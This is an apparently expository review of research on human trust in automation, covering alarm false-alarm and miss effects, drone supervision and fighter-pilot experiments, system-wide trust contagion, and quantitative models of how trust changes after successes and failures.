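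In adaptive trust calibration, the programme's most ambitious idea, the machine would estimate the user's mental model while they work together. It would monitor the operator's workload and fatigue, how she uses the controls and perhaps where she looks. If it inferred that she had mistaken the detour for a fault, it could show her that fog had closed the landing site, or it could schedule training. Chancey and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong estimate could make calibration worse. They suggest starting with displays for air-taxi passengers, where a mistake would not endanger the flight, and they call the framework an initial proposal that research has yet to validate.

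The programme also borrows its methods from alarm research. Chancey and colleagues cite the flight-simulation experiment on compliance and reliance as one example of a suitable questionnaire and controlled design. Using the same questionnaire for alarms and drones would make the results easier to compare, but it wouldn't show that the answers had the same causes. The theory also assumes that the designer's picture of the system is accurate. A designer who has never seen the delivery robot in a crowded ward may overrate it, and a user who shared that picture would overtrust the robot.

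### Why they might not

The National Academies committee objects that many studies define trust as reliance or compliance, and that researchers neglect the organisation around the machine and how goals change and conflict. Most researchers assume that the person and the machine share a goal. In the hospital, the technician wants every robot moving, a nurse wants insulin for her ward now, and the robot follows a priority list that managers wrote. The nurse may consider the robot perfectly dependable and still not trust it to help her.

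Dependence can also be a poor guide to whether trust is appropriate. The committee draws here on a 2021 article by Erin Chiou and John Lee (of Lee and See). A person may be right to rely on a machine that does a task worse than she would, because this frees her for something more important. A researcher who compared only their accuracy would call this overtrust. When the person and the machine do well and badly on the same occasions, calibration makes no difference. If the technician and the robot both overlook glass doors, for example, the robot is about as likely to hit one whichever of them is steering.

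Supporters of transfer can answer much of this. Lee and See separate trust from dependence, and their definition of trust refers to a person's goals, so they could say the nurse has little trust in the robot's purpose. The objection about goals therefore counts more against extrapolating from the alarm task, where the experimenter sets the goal, than against their theory. The committee also accepts that reliance and compliance may be sensible measures when a machine has a narrow, well-defined role. The robot's obstacle sensor has such a role, but its route planner does not.

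Chiou and Jessica Lee later proposed a more radical alternative in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. They argue that earlier research presumes supervisory control, in which a person oversees a capable machine and researchers usually measure how well signals are distinguished from noise. Designers who take this view try to give the person the right information at the right time. Chiou and Lee accept that information matters but see trust as a relationship that develops as the person and machine respond to each other. They focus on responsivity, a machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations.

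They propose five criteria for responsiveness: ability, human-centredness, collaboration, contextualisation and prioritisation. A responsive delivery robot, for example, would notice that the technician had missed a warning and tell her in good time that it could not operate a lift. It would also prioritise the hospital's goals over hers when the two conflicted. That might well make her trust it less, so making a machine more responsive does not necessarily increase trust in it.

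Chiou and Lee concede that critics want the relational view in a testable form. They know of no instrument for measuring responsivity and are still developing their own. Their literature search found 2,981 titles. They are reviewing 315 of these closely and so far report substantial support for all five criteria. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it is hard to imagine a study finding that machines should lack ability or ignore their context, and only some of the studies connect these qualities with trust. A supporter of transfer could also argue that responding well is part of good performance, which Lee and See's account already covers.

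Johnson and Bradshaw, whose work the committee uses, start from interdependence. They define directability as the ability to influence others' behaviour and be influenced by them. The technician and the robot can redirect each other, while a tenant can do little to a smoke detector except silence it. Verhagen et al., in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, distinguish four relationships: complete independence, complementary independence, optional interdependence and required interdependence. In required interdependence, neither party can do a job competently alone, but they can do it together.

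The size of alarm effects depends partly on whether the user has an alternative to the machine. A technician who loses trust in the robot can stop using it if a porter could easily carry the medicines, but she must keep working with it if she has no porter to send and the robot cannot get through the fire doors without her. The same needless stops might lower her trust equally in both cases but change her behaviour much less when she has no porter. Lee and See's distinction between attitude and behaviour allows for this, but it could not be detected from compliance rates in an alarm experiment.

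Desai, Stubbs and colleagues (2009), in *Creating trustworthy robots*, surveyed work on trust in automation for lessons and found that robots pose new practical challenges in reliability, capability and adjustable autonomy. With adjustable autonomy, the technician might respond to a collision by letting the delivery robot keep planning routes but steering it through crowded areas herself. An experimenter who recorded only whether she used the robot would miss this change. Desai and colleagues also ran a preliminary web questionnaire on people's biases about autonomous robots, but their case rests mainly on the survey of earlier work.

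### Predictions an experiment could check

The simplest test of transfer would vary only the type of error the robot makes. One group would work with a robot that often stopped needlessly, and another with a robot that missed obstacles equally often. If the laboratory pattern holds, needless stops should make people override the robot without looking, and may also make them watch its camera more while it is moving. Missed obstacles should make people watch more but not affect overrides. A different pattern would be evidence that not even the direction of the laboratory effects transfers to the part of the robot where the case for transfer is strongest.

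Lee and See's account also predicts that trust will matter more as the robot becomes more complex. Adding trust to reliability should therefore improve predictions of users' behaviour more for a robot that plans its own routes than for one that follows a line on the floor. Testing the NASA theory requires both a good robot and a bad one. Training that brings users' mental models closer to the designer's should raise trust in the good robot and lower it in the bad one. If it raised trust in both, it would not be improving users' calibration.

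If the National Academies committee is right, people with different goals will respond differently to identical errors. Researchers could test this with what the committee calls situation structures, tables that show each party's choices and how each party's outcome depends on what the other does. Every participant would see a hospital delivery robot with the same stops, routes and delays. Some would earn a bonus for all deliveries in the hospital, which the robot's rules also favour, and others only for deliveries to their own ward. If the robot's error record alone determines trust, both groups should trust it equally. A difference would show that error rates are not enough to explain trust, but it would not refute Lee and See, who also expect goals to matter.

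A different design would be needed to test whether trust depends only on what people learn about the robot's performance, process and purpose, or also on the exchange itself, as the relational account holds. One participant would work with the robot and redirect it when necessary, while a second would watch a recording of the same session with the same information on screen. The two should trust the robot about equally if only the information matters, and differently if the exchange matters too.

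People may say they trust a robot more when they control it. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* cites such a result and questions what it measures, since trust means accepting vulnerability and control reduces that vulnerability. After the session, both participants should therefore do a task in which they depend on the robot and cannot intervene. The review describes a virtual-reality game, PARTNER, that creates such situations. A person and a robot must cooperate to escape from a series of rooms, and the robot can save the player from a fall or let them fall.

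## Simulator experiments with alarms in drone supervision

Approximating such tests in a simulator costs less than building a robot that fails on command. An experimenter can keep the false alarms and misses from the gauge task but put the participant in charge of simulated drones.

In an earlier alarm study with drones, *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, participants flew the simulated aircraft themselves. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* describes a similar experiment in which participants did a manual tracking task in a simulated farm vehicle while an imperfect system helped them avoid collisions. How they relied on the system depended on which kind of error it made, and they trusted it less when its errors were recent. In the newer experiments, participants supervise instead of steering, which is the job that planners of drone fleets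 intend for human operators.

### Making errors equally noticeable

One explanation Dixon and colleagues gave for the wider effect of false alarms in the joystick experiment was that people notice false alarms more than misses. If so, the asymmetry came from how the experiment presented errors and might disappear in a drone control room with different displays.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants monitor simulated drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. They made the aid's false alarms and misses equally noticeable, then measured participants' trust, compliance and reliance.

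Yamani's 2025 slides, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, described the same experiment while the article was still under review. The aid had four versions. One was always right, and the other three were right 70 per cent of the time. Of these three, one was prone to false alarms, one was prone to misses, and the last presumably made both kinds of error. Participants rated their trust on a general questionnaire and on the one Chancey used in his alarm experiment, which covers performance, process and purpose.

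False alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts on all three grounds. According to Yamani, trust grew during the session only among people whose aid was always right. Behaviour, however, depended on the type of error. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one.

An invented example shows how supervisors could trust two aids equally but respond to them in opposite ways. Suppose the drones have 100 encounters, 50 of which would end in a collision if nobody acted, and each aid is wrong in 30. The first aid's errors are all false alarms, so it gives 80 warnings, of which 50 are justified, and is correct all 20 times it stays silent. The second aid's errors are all misses, so it gives 20 warnings, all justified, and is correct only 50 of the 80 times it stays silent. A supervisor who kept track would doubt the first aid's warnings and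 the second aid's silences, but could reasonably give both the same rating for overall trust.

A manager who asked operators how much they trust a collision warning would therefore learn little about what they do when it sounds. It would be better to ask separately how often they expect a warning to be justified and how often they expect there to be no danger when the alarm is silent.

According to the notes to Yamani's slides, trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. This result is preliminary because it comes from slides rather than a reviewed article. Errors lowered trust, which may be why participants complied less with an imperfect aid than with a perfect one. But trust cannot be the main reason they complied less with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, because they trusted those two about equally. The accuracy of the warnings is a more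 likely explanation, as Meyer's analysis would predict.

Making misses and false alarms equally noticeable answers a theoretical question but makes the experiment less realistic. A supervisor in a control room notices a needless warning at once. If the aid fails to warn her and two drones pass ten metres apart, she may never learn of the error, but if they collide she will remember it for years. Misses in a real fleet might therefore barely reduce trust in the aid for months and then reduce it sharply in one afternoon. The equal loss of trust found in the simulator is a poor guide to the effect of misses in either situation.

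### How the result compares with the alarm experiment

Chancey and Handley's flight-simulation experiment is the natural comparison, because both studies use the same trust questionnaire and the same distinction between compliance and reliance.

| | Alarm experiment | Drone experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 68 |
| Main task | Flying a simulated aircraft | Monitoring simulated drones |
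| Machine that errs | Signalling system | Collision-avoidance aid |
| Reliability | 90 and 60 per cent | 100 and 70 per cent |
| Risk | High for half the participants, low for the rest | Not varied |
| Compliance | Affected by false alarms, not by misses | Lower with false alarms than with misses |
| Reliance | Affected by misses, not by false alarms | Lower with misses than with false alarms |
| Does trust mediate? | For compliance, not for reliance | The same, in preliminary results |

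Both effects had the same direction in drone supervision, but the claim that carried over is weaker than the original. Chancey and Handley concluded that false alarms did not affect reliance. Jackson and colleagues report that reliance was higher with false alarms than with misses, which would also be true if false alarms lowered reliance a little and misses lowered it a lot. The spillover from false alarms to reliance that Dixon and colleagues observed could therefore still occur in the drone task. Comparing the false-alarm-prone aid with the perfect one would show whether it does.

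The sizes of the effects are harder to compare, because an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time falls between the two reliability levels in the alarm experiment. A difference in compliance could also come from the task or the display.

Another difference is that only the alarm experiment compared levels of risk. The links through particular grounds of trust appeared only in its high-risk group. Without that comparison in the drone experiment, we don't know whether supervisors would rely more on trust when a collision could happen over a city street than when it would only lose them a few points.

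The drone experiment also does not settle why trust should matter for compliance but not for reliance. Chancey and Handley argue that silence presents no salient choice. This could be true even when the aid's errors are salient, since a supervisor may notice that the aid missed a conflict and still have nothing to decide the next time it is quiet. An experimenter could test the explanation by requiring some supervisors to press a button confirming each silence and letting the others do nothing. If the explanation is right, trust should predict reliance only among those who have to press the button.

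The researchers behind the two experiments are connected. Eric Chancey, who leads the NASA research group on human-autonomy teaming, co-wrote both articles. He earned his doctorate at Old Dominion University, where Yamani, who co-wrote the drone article, is a professor. The experiments share definitions and questionnaires, which makes the comparison more direct, but any quirk in the measures would affect both. A replication by an unrelated laboratory would therefore add more than another from the same group.

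### One bad aid among several

A person who supervises several drones also has to decide how much one drone's errors should lower their trust in the others. Keller and Rice (2010), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants monitor two gauges during a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own aid, one less reliable than the other. Participants tended to treat the two aids as a unit, so the less reliable aid lowered their trust in the more reliable one.

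People busy with another task might judge two aids together just to save effort. Rice and Geels therefore removed the tracking task and raised the number of aids to four, but the unreliable automation still lowered trust in the reliable automation beside it. Researchers call this system-wide trust, a contagion effect or a pull-down effect.

However, people do distinguish between the parts of a system. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, simulated a search of an office building by ground robots. Participants watched video clips from the rooms, which might show a terrorist, a bomb, an unconscious civilian or nothing, and received advice from two aids. They could tell which aid was better and adjusted their trust and reliance to match, but the reliability of one aid also affected how they judged the other. Trust in specific parts and system-wide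 trust are better understood as the ends of a scale than as two strategies people choose between.

In Ross's experiments, both the size and direction of the shift depended on whether participants believed they were working with two people, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots. A bad partner may therefore sometimes make a good one look better by contrast. Participants were also less likely to agree with a human partner who had just made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error. A rule learned from two identical gauges is unlikely to hold unchanged for a team that mixes people with different kinds of drone.

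A failure can lower trust in more than the machine that failed. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, asked 392 people in India and the United States to imagine themselves on an airliner. Those who read that the oxygen mask system had failed reported less trust in other devices on board, such as the autopilot, landing gear and seat video screens, and in the crew, the maintenance staff and the airline's chief executive. The American participants reacted more strongly than the Indian ones, and emotions explained part of the drop in trust.

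These imaginary passengers may not have made a mistake, since an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may well neglect its landing gear. System-wide trust is a bias if the parts fail for unrelated reasons, but two drones from one manufacturer usually have a common cause of failure.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a supervisor has two drones running the same software. She thinks the software is equally likely to be sound, with errors in 5 per cent of encounters, or faulty, with errors in 40 per cent. She therefore expects each drone to err in about 22 per cent of encounters. If the first drone errs in its first encounter, she should raise her estimate for the second to about 36 per cent, although the second has made no errors. If the second drone then handles ten encounters without an error, her estimate for it should fall to about 8 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if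 the first drone had never flown.

Judging the drones together is therefore sensible at first and makes little difference once each has its own record. A loss of trust in one drone would be a clear error only if it were large and persisted despite that drone's good record. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets each aid's reliability separately, so a participant who assumes that the aids' failures share a cause will wrongly look biased, unless she has been told that the aids are unrelated.

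Similar questions arise with cars. In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez (2022) says it is unresolved whether drivers trust each subsystem separately or whether a failure in one, such as adaptive cruise control, also lowers their trust in the others.

### From gauges to drones

In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones on their way to goal locations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson varied reliability (60 or 90 per cent) and the type of error (false alarms or misses). Participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when they also monitored a low-reliability one.

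The multitasking and the two types of error both had precedents, although the thesis presents them as new. Keller and Rice's participants already had a tracking task, and *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* had combined system-wide trust with Meyer's distinction, as had a journal article, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). Jackson's more useful contribution was to make the good and bad components vehicles, each heading for a destination, instead of aids attached to gauges.

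Workload alone would probably have made supervisors rely more on the good drone, because a supervisor kept busy by one drone has less time to check the other. Their lower use of the good drone therefore suggests that the bad one had changed their opinion of it. However, this result comes from a thesis, which has not gone through journal review. The participants also had little experience with either drone, so some of the contagion may have been reasonable.

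### Fighter pilots and their wingmen

Professional operators might be better at judging each machine separately. The journal article *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues, examines this possibility. Dolan (2024) reports its results in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Slides by Mator and Piper, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe the procedure as it stood during data collection, when the researchers planned for 16 pilots.

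Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots each flew six scenarios with four drones in an immersive cockpit simulator. In two scenarios all the drones behaved perfectly. In each of the other four, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset, so no error went unnoticed. At the end of each scenario the pilot chose one of the four drones to strike an important ground target. Pilots also rated their trust and how mentally demanding the task had been with each drone.

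The erring drones raised the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable drones. The researchers had expected that pilots might distinguish between the drones more easily if they looked different. Some scenarios therefore used four drones of one type, either SNAKE or LION, and others used two of each. Mixing the types made no significant difference. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may have given pilots too little reason to care which type they had.

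Dolan takes the result to mean that experienced pilots can tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, and that the pull-down effect can be mitigated. The first claim is plausible. But Lyons claims only to have found no evidence of contagion, and stresses that this was one study with a small sample. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings in two conditions, with 13 pilots, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, so the study could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect.

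The choice of a drone for the strike also could not have revealed whether one lagging drone lowered a pilot's trust in the other three. If it had lowered his trust in all three equally, he would still have picked one of them, since they remained better than the one that lagged. The choice shows which of the four drones he trusts most, but not how much he trusts any of them. A better behavioural test would add the option of flying the strike himself.

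The pilots and the participants in Jackson's thesis also differed in more than expertise. The drone that lagged made a mild error and corrected it unaided, whereas a drone with 60 per cent reliability fails repeatedly. Each pilot encountered four errors in 24 observations of a drone. The lag was also visible in one particular aircraft, which may make it easier to blame that aircraft alone. Students might have passed the same test. Testing students and pilots in the same simulator, with the same errors, would separate the effect of expertise from that of the other differences.

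### The same machine in a new setting

The lagging drone is unusual in this research because the error was in the drone's own flying. Jackson and colleagues instead tested a collision-avoidance aid whose errors were false alarms and misses. Their experiment is good evidence that people's responses to such errors persist when the task and display change. It is much weaker evidence about machines that act rather than signal, because participants did not have to judge a drone's choice of route or decide whether to overrule it.

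To bring the task closer to autonomy, researchers could make a small change and let the aid steer the drones apart by itself, with the supervisor able to cancel the manoeuvre. A false alarm would then be a needless detour and a miss would be a near-collision, but the number of each error could stay the same. If supervisors cancelled needless detours as readily as they now ignore false warnings, the finding would hold when the machine changes as well as when its surroundings do. They might well cancel fewer, because allowing a detour takes no effort, unlike obeying a warning.

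The frequency of errors is a separate problem. In one slide, Yamani describes the error rates of the previous experiments, around 30 per cent, as unrealistically high. At that rate, a supervisor with 60 encounters an hour would see 18 errors an hour. If the aid erred once in 1,000 encounters, she would see one error about every 17 hours and could work two full shifts without seeing any.

Her trust would then rest mostly on long runs without an error. For a shift or two at a time, her experience would be like that of the participants whose aid was always right, the only ones whose trust grew during the session. Then the aid would fail, perhaps when she had stopped watching. None of the four versions of the aid reproduces a failure after such a long run, because participants with a 70 per cent aid saw errors too often to build up that confidence, and those with a perfect aid never saw an error.

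The objection is weaker than it looks for false alarms. When real conflicts are rare, most warnings from even an accurate aid can be false, as with the fire detector that was right on 99 per cent of nights but whose alarms were mostly false. In the invented example of the 70 per cent aid, 50 of 80 warnings were justified. A supervisor can therefore have more reason to ignore warnings from a far better aid than from a poor one in the laboratory. The high error rates in the experiments exaggerate how often people encounter misses, but the experiments also make danger common, so they may understate the proportion of warnings that are false.

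Yamani describes another experiment with highly reliable automation. Participants monitor simulated flights at MPATH, a ground control station that NASA built for research, while they enter data and perform a detection task. The task measures workload by how fast they react to an occasional signal. The researchers are testing whether they can measure changes in workload and in readiness to intervene. Because the automation so rarely errs, there are too few responses to estimate compliance or reliance, but the experiment can examine how prepared a supervisor is to step in after seeing almost nothing go wrong.

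## Measurements and models of trust over time

A questionnaire at the end of a session cannot show how trust builds up over a long run without errors, or how it changes when an error ends that run. Suppose two people supervise the same drone, and both finish the day with a trust rating of 60 out of 100. One began at 30 and gained confidence all afternoon, while the other began at 95 and lost 35 points ten minutes ago, when the drone flew towards a mast. They may well behave differently tomorrow despite their identical ratings. The questionnaire can also miss the effect of an error if it came early and later successes restored the supervisor's trust.

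### Trust after every trial

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked participants to rate their trust after every trial instead. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended the left or right picture, and participants made a final choice and saw whether that choice was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a slider, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time for different groups.

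The table gives the average change in trust after each combination of events. Two other combinations, in which participants abandoned an answer that the aid had agreed with, hardly ever occurred.

| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
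| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it. People show the same asymmetry with machines that act. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with pumps that could work automatically. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. Failures were rare in that study, but the least reliable picture aid made 12 errors in 40 trials, so the asymmetry does not depend on failures being rare.

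A wrong recommendation also reduced trust in the aid more when participants abandoned a right answer to follow it (5.0 points) than when they kept their answer (3.7). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. A right recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). They call this a contrast effect, because people seem to judge the aid against their own performance. They consider both effects irrational.

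That verdict may be too harsh. A correct recommendation is probably better evidence of a good aid when the participant got the picture wrong than when the picture was easy. Participants also chose when to follow the aid. They probably followed it more readily when they trusted it more, so they had more trust to lose when it was wrong.

A realistic model needs these changes in trust to shrink rather than stay the same size. On average, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by about 4.3 points and a right one raised it by about 1.5. If every change were that size, trust would keep rising for any aid that was right more than about 74 per cent of the time, and keep falling for any worse one. With an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, trust would rise by about 90 points in 100 trials.

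### Trust as a count of good and bad experiences

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a rule with this property. They treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve confined to that range, whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Here α represents good experience with the machine and β bad experience. The predicted level of trust is the average of the curve:

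trust = α ÷ (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount, the success weight, to α, and each failure adds a different fixed amount, the failure weight, to β. The starting values and the weights differ from person to person.

Suppose a technician begins with α = 8 and β = 2, so her trust in a robot, α ÷ (α + β), is 0.80. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β. One failure raises β to 5 and lowers her trust to 8 ÷ 13, or 0.62. The next success raises α to 9 but her trust only to 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64. She needs twelve successes in all, which raise α to 20, to return to 0.80.

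If the robot then fails again, her trust drops to 20 ÷ 28, or 0.71. This drop is less than half the size of the first because the technician now has more experience with the robot, but she will again need twelve successes to recover. In this model, experience makes each drop smaller but does not speed up recovery. Recovery takes longer when trust starts higher. Someone with the same weights who started at 0.95 would need 57 successes to make up for one failure.

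If the robot's reliability, r, stays constant, trust eventually settles at

r × success weight ÷ [r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight].

If a robot succeeds nine times in ten, the technician's trust settles at 0.75. It would settle at 0.90, the robot's actual reliability, only if her two weights were equal. It is hard to say whether 0.75 is too little trust, because positions on the trust slider aren't probabilities.

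Trust can fall faster than it rises even in a person who weighs successes and failures equally. At a trust level of 0.75, a failure lowers that person's trust three times as much as a success raises it, because trust has three times as far to fall as to rise. In the picture experiment, average trust ended between 57 and 82 points, depending on the aid's reliability, so the three-to-one ratio found in that experiment is weak evidence that participants gave failures extra weight.

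Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who had controlled four simulated drones with a joystick while an automatic detector looked for threats in the drones' images. The detector was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each participant, the model learned typical values from the other 38 people and adjusted them to the participant's first ten ratings. After that, it received only every tenth rating and predicted the rest.

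The Beta model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older model by Lee and Moray and 0.139 for one called Optimo. Optimo was at a disadvantage because its original version also uses the person's interventions, which Guo and Yang left out to give all three models the same information. The Beta model was less accurate when ratings corrected it less often. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25th trial.

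### Three types of people

The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants by how well it predicted their ratings and by their average trust in the detector, and found three types. Bayesian decision makers changed their trust much as the model predicts. Disbelievers gave very low ratings almost throughout. Oscillators' ratings swung widely. Because a large prediction error defines this last type, it may combine people whose trust swung for quite different reasons.

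Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types in a similar task with 130 people and a less accurate detector, which was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time. They classified 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. Disbelievers also behaved differently, which does not always follow from a difference in stated trust. They acted on the detector's advice without checking it in 18 per cent of trials, compared with 42 per cent for Bayesian decision makers. Checking meant looking away from a tracking task, and disbelievers scored lower on that task.

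Averaged over all participants, the fitted weight was 2.57 for a failure and 1.64 for a success. But among the Bayesian decision makers, who made up 70 per cent of the sample, successes weighed slightly more than failures, at 2.21 against 1.88. The overall average was higher for failures because of the disbelievers, whose weights were 6.48 for a failure and 0.43 for a success. A designer who assumed that every user gave failures much more weight than successes would therefore be wrong about most people in this experiment.

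Chung and Yang also tried to predict each person's type from a questionnaire completed beforehand. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation, while oscillators scored higher on extraversion and positive mood. A decision tree based on the questionnaire classified 70 per cent of people correctly, which is no better than labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker. It identified most disbelievers and all the oscillators, so it might help with screening, but it must also have misclassified many Bayesian decision makers.

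The model also counts false alarms and misses as the same kind of failure, as Chung and Yang acknowledge, which is a more serious limitation for alarm research. In the group with 62 per cent reliability, the detector gave 36 false alarms and missed two threats, so only 18 per cent of its alarms were true but 96 per cent of its silences were correct. In the group with 70 per cent reliability, it gave 20 false alarms and missed ten threats, so 67 per cent of its alarms and 75 per cent of its silences were correct. People should respond very differently to these two detectors, but the model distinguishes them only by their total failures, 38 and 30. Predicting compliance and reliance would require at least separate counts for alarms and silences.

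### What the update rule needs from a machine

Guo and Yang write about human-robot teaming, but their participants rated a detector. Other researchers have studied changing trust in richer tasks. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) used a simulated robot that picks up objects and sometimes asks for help. In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023), the robots take part in a simulated rescue and can refuse orders. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), people wore sensors while they worked with a system that classified satellite data.

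| Study | Machine | Role | People | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Picture-recognition aid | Recommender | 75 | After each of 40 trials |
| Guo and Yang | Threat detector for drones | Detector | 39 | After each of 100 trials |
| Chung and Yang | Threat detector for drones | Detector | 130 | After each of 100 trials |
| *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* | Satellite-data classifier | Recommender | 12 | Every 45 seconds |
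| Mangalindan and colleagues | Simulated robot with an arm | Acting robot | 33 | After each shelf of objects |
| Li and Zhang | Two simulated rescue robots | Acting robots | 16 | After practice and after each condition |

Among these studies, only those of detectors and recommenders collected trust ratings after every trial. In the studies of robots that act, researchers had to infer most changes in trust from people's behavior.

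The Beta rule requires a success or a failure after each task. Guo and Yang list this among its limitations, along with the assumptions that the person learns the result immediately and that the machine's ability stays constant. The hospital delivery robot would violate all of these assumptions.

Partial success is the easiest to handle. The delivery robot's reliability could be 95 or 70 per cent, depending on how slow a route must be to count as a failure. With the technician's weights of 1 for success and 3 for failure, the model predicts that her trust will settle at 0.86 or 0.44 respectively. A researcher could avoid the cut-off by having a half-successful delivery add half the success weight to α and half the failure weight to β, but would still have to decide which deliveries were half-successful.

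The model only adds up good and bad experiences, so their order does not affect the result. The technician's trust ends at 0.80 whether the one failure comes before or after the twelve successes. The model can therefore add a failure late and still reach the same final value. Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has moved, an error the person discovers only on arriving. Ignoring order is another weakness of the model, though, because people seem to care about it. In the farm-vehicle experiment, they trusted the collision aid less when its errors were recent.

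When a person doesn't observe a robot's failure, the robot's records don't match the person's experience. Suppose the robot fails in one delivery out of ten, but the technician hears about only half of these failures and assumes the other deliveries succeeded. A model using the robot's records would predict that her trust settles at 0.75, but based on the failures she knows about, it would settle at 0.86. A robot that relied on the model might try to win back trust that she had never lost.

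Because the model assumes constant ability, its predictions of trust change too slowly after long use. After 1,000 deliveries, 900 of them successful, the technician's trust would be about 0.75. If a faulty software update then made every delivery fail, the model predicts that her trust would fall to 0.50 only after 202 consecutive failures. A real technician would lose trust much sooner. Giving older experiences less weight could correct both this problem and the model's failure to account for the order of successes and failures, but trust would then never settle as firmly as Guo and Yang's model predicts.

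### A robot that asks for help

Mangalindan and colleagues used a different model, which allows the effect of a success to depend on the task. Participants watched video from a simulated robot that took objects from grocery shelves. Some objects were easy to reach, and others were hard to reach because obstacles blocked the way. For each object, the robot either tried by itself, in which case the participant could interrupt, or asked the participant to take over with a joystick. The robot had a 97 per cent chance of success with easy objects and 75 per cent with hard ones.

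The researchers treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and estimated it mainly from when the 33 supervisors interrupted the robot. With easy objects, supervisors almost always let the robot continue, whatever their estimated trust. With hard objects, they let it continue 94 per cent of the time when estimated trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. This agrees with Chancey and Handley's view that trust guides behaviour mainly when something is at risk.

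The table gives the estimated probability that each event would change a supervisor's trust. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Success with an easy object | 0 (0.09) | 0 (0.04) |
| Success with a hard object | 0.64 (0.27) | 0 (0.04) |
| Failure with an easy object | 0 (0.56) | 0.71 (0.19) |
| Failure with a hard object | 0.12 (0.30) | 0.33 (0.07) |
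| Request for help with an easy object | 0 (0.34) | 0 (0.11) |
| Request for help with a hard object | 0.13 (0.17) | 0 (0.06) |

Failures lowered trust, as they did with detectors and recommenders, but the speed of recovery depended on the task. Successes with easy objects did not restore lost trust, but a single success with a hard object probably did. In the picture experiment, trust also rose more when the aid was right about something the participant had gotten wrong. People may therefore give a machine more credit for difficult successes, whether it recommends or acts. The Beta rule would have to change to reflect this, because it gives every success the same weight. Researchers have also used physical robots to study whether trust carries over from one robot task to another.

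If needless requests for help act like false alarms, requests about easy objects should lower trust. The estimates show no such effect, but each supervisor received only about four of these requests, too few to rule it out. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help with hard objects can repair trust, but the supporting estimate, 0.13, is smaller than its standard error.

When a supervisor interrupted the robot and took over, nobody could know whether it would have succeeded. The researchers counted every interruption as a bad experience, because the supervisor had presumably expected a failure. Their trust estimates rose with the supervisors' own ratings. However, no supervisor gave a rating below 3 on the scale from 0 to 10, so "low" trust in this model may mean moderate trust.

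The researchers then used the model to control the robot. The robot never asked for help with easy objects, and it asked for help with hard ones unless the estimated probability of high trust exceeded 0.73. Eighteen new participants worked with this trust-aware robot and with one that never asked for help. A success without help earned three points, a request for help earned one, an interruption earned none, and a failure lost four. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, and participants reported trusting the trust-aware robot more.

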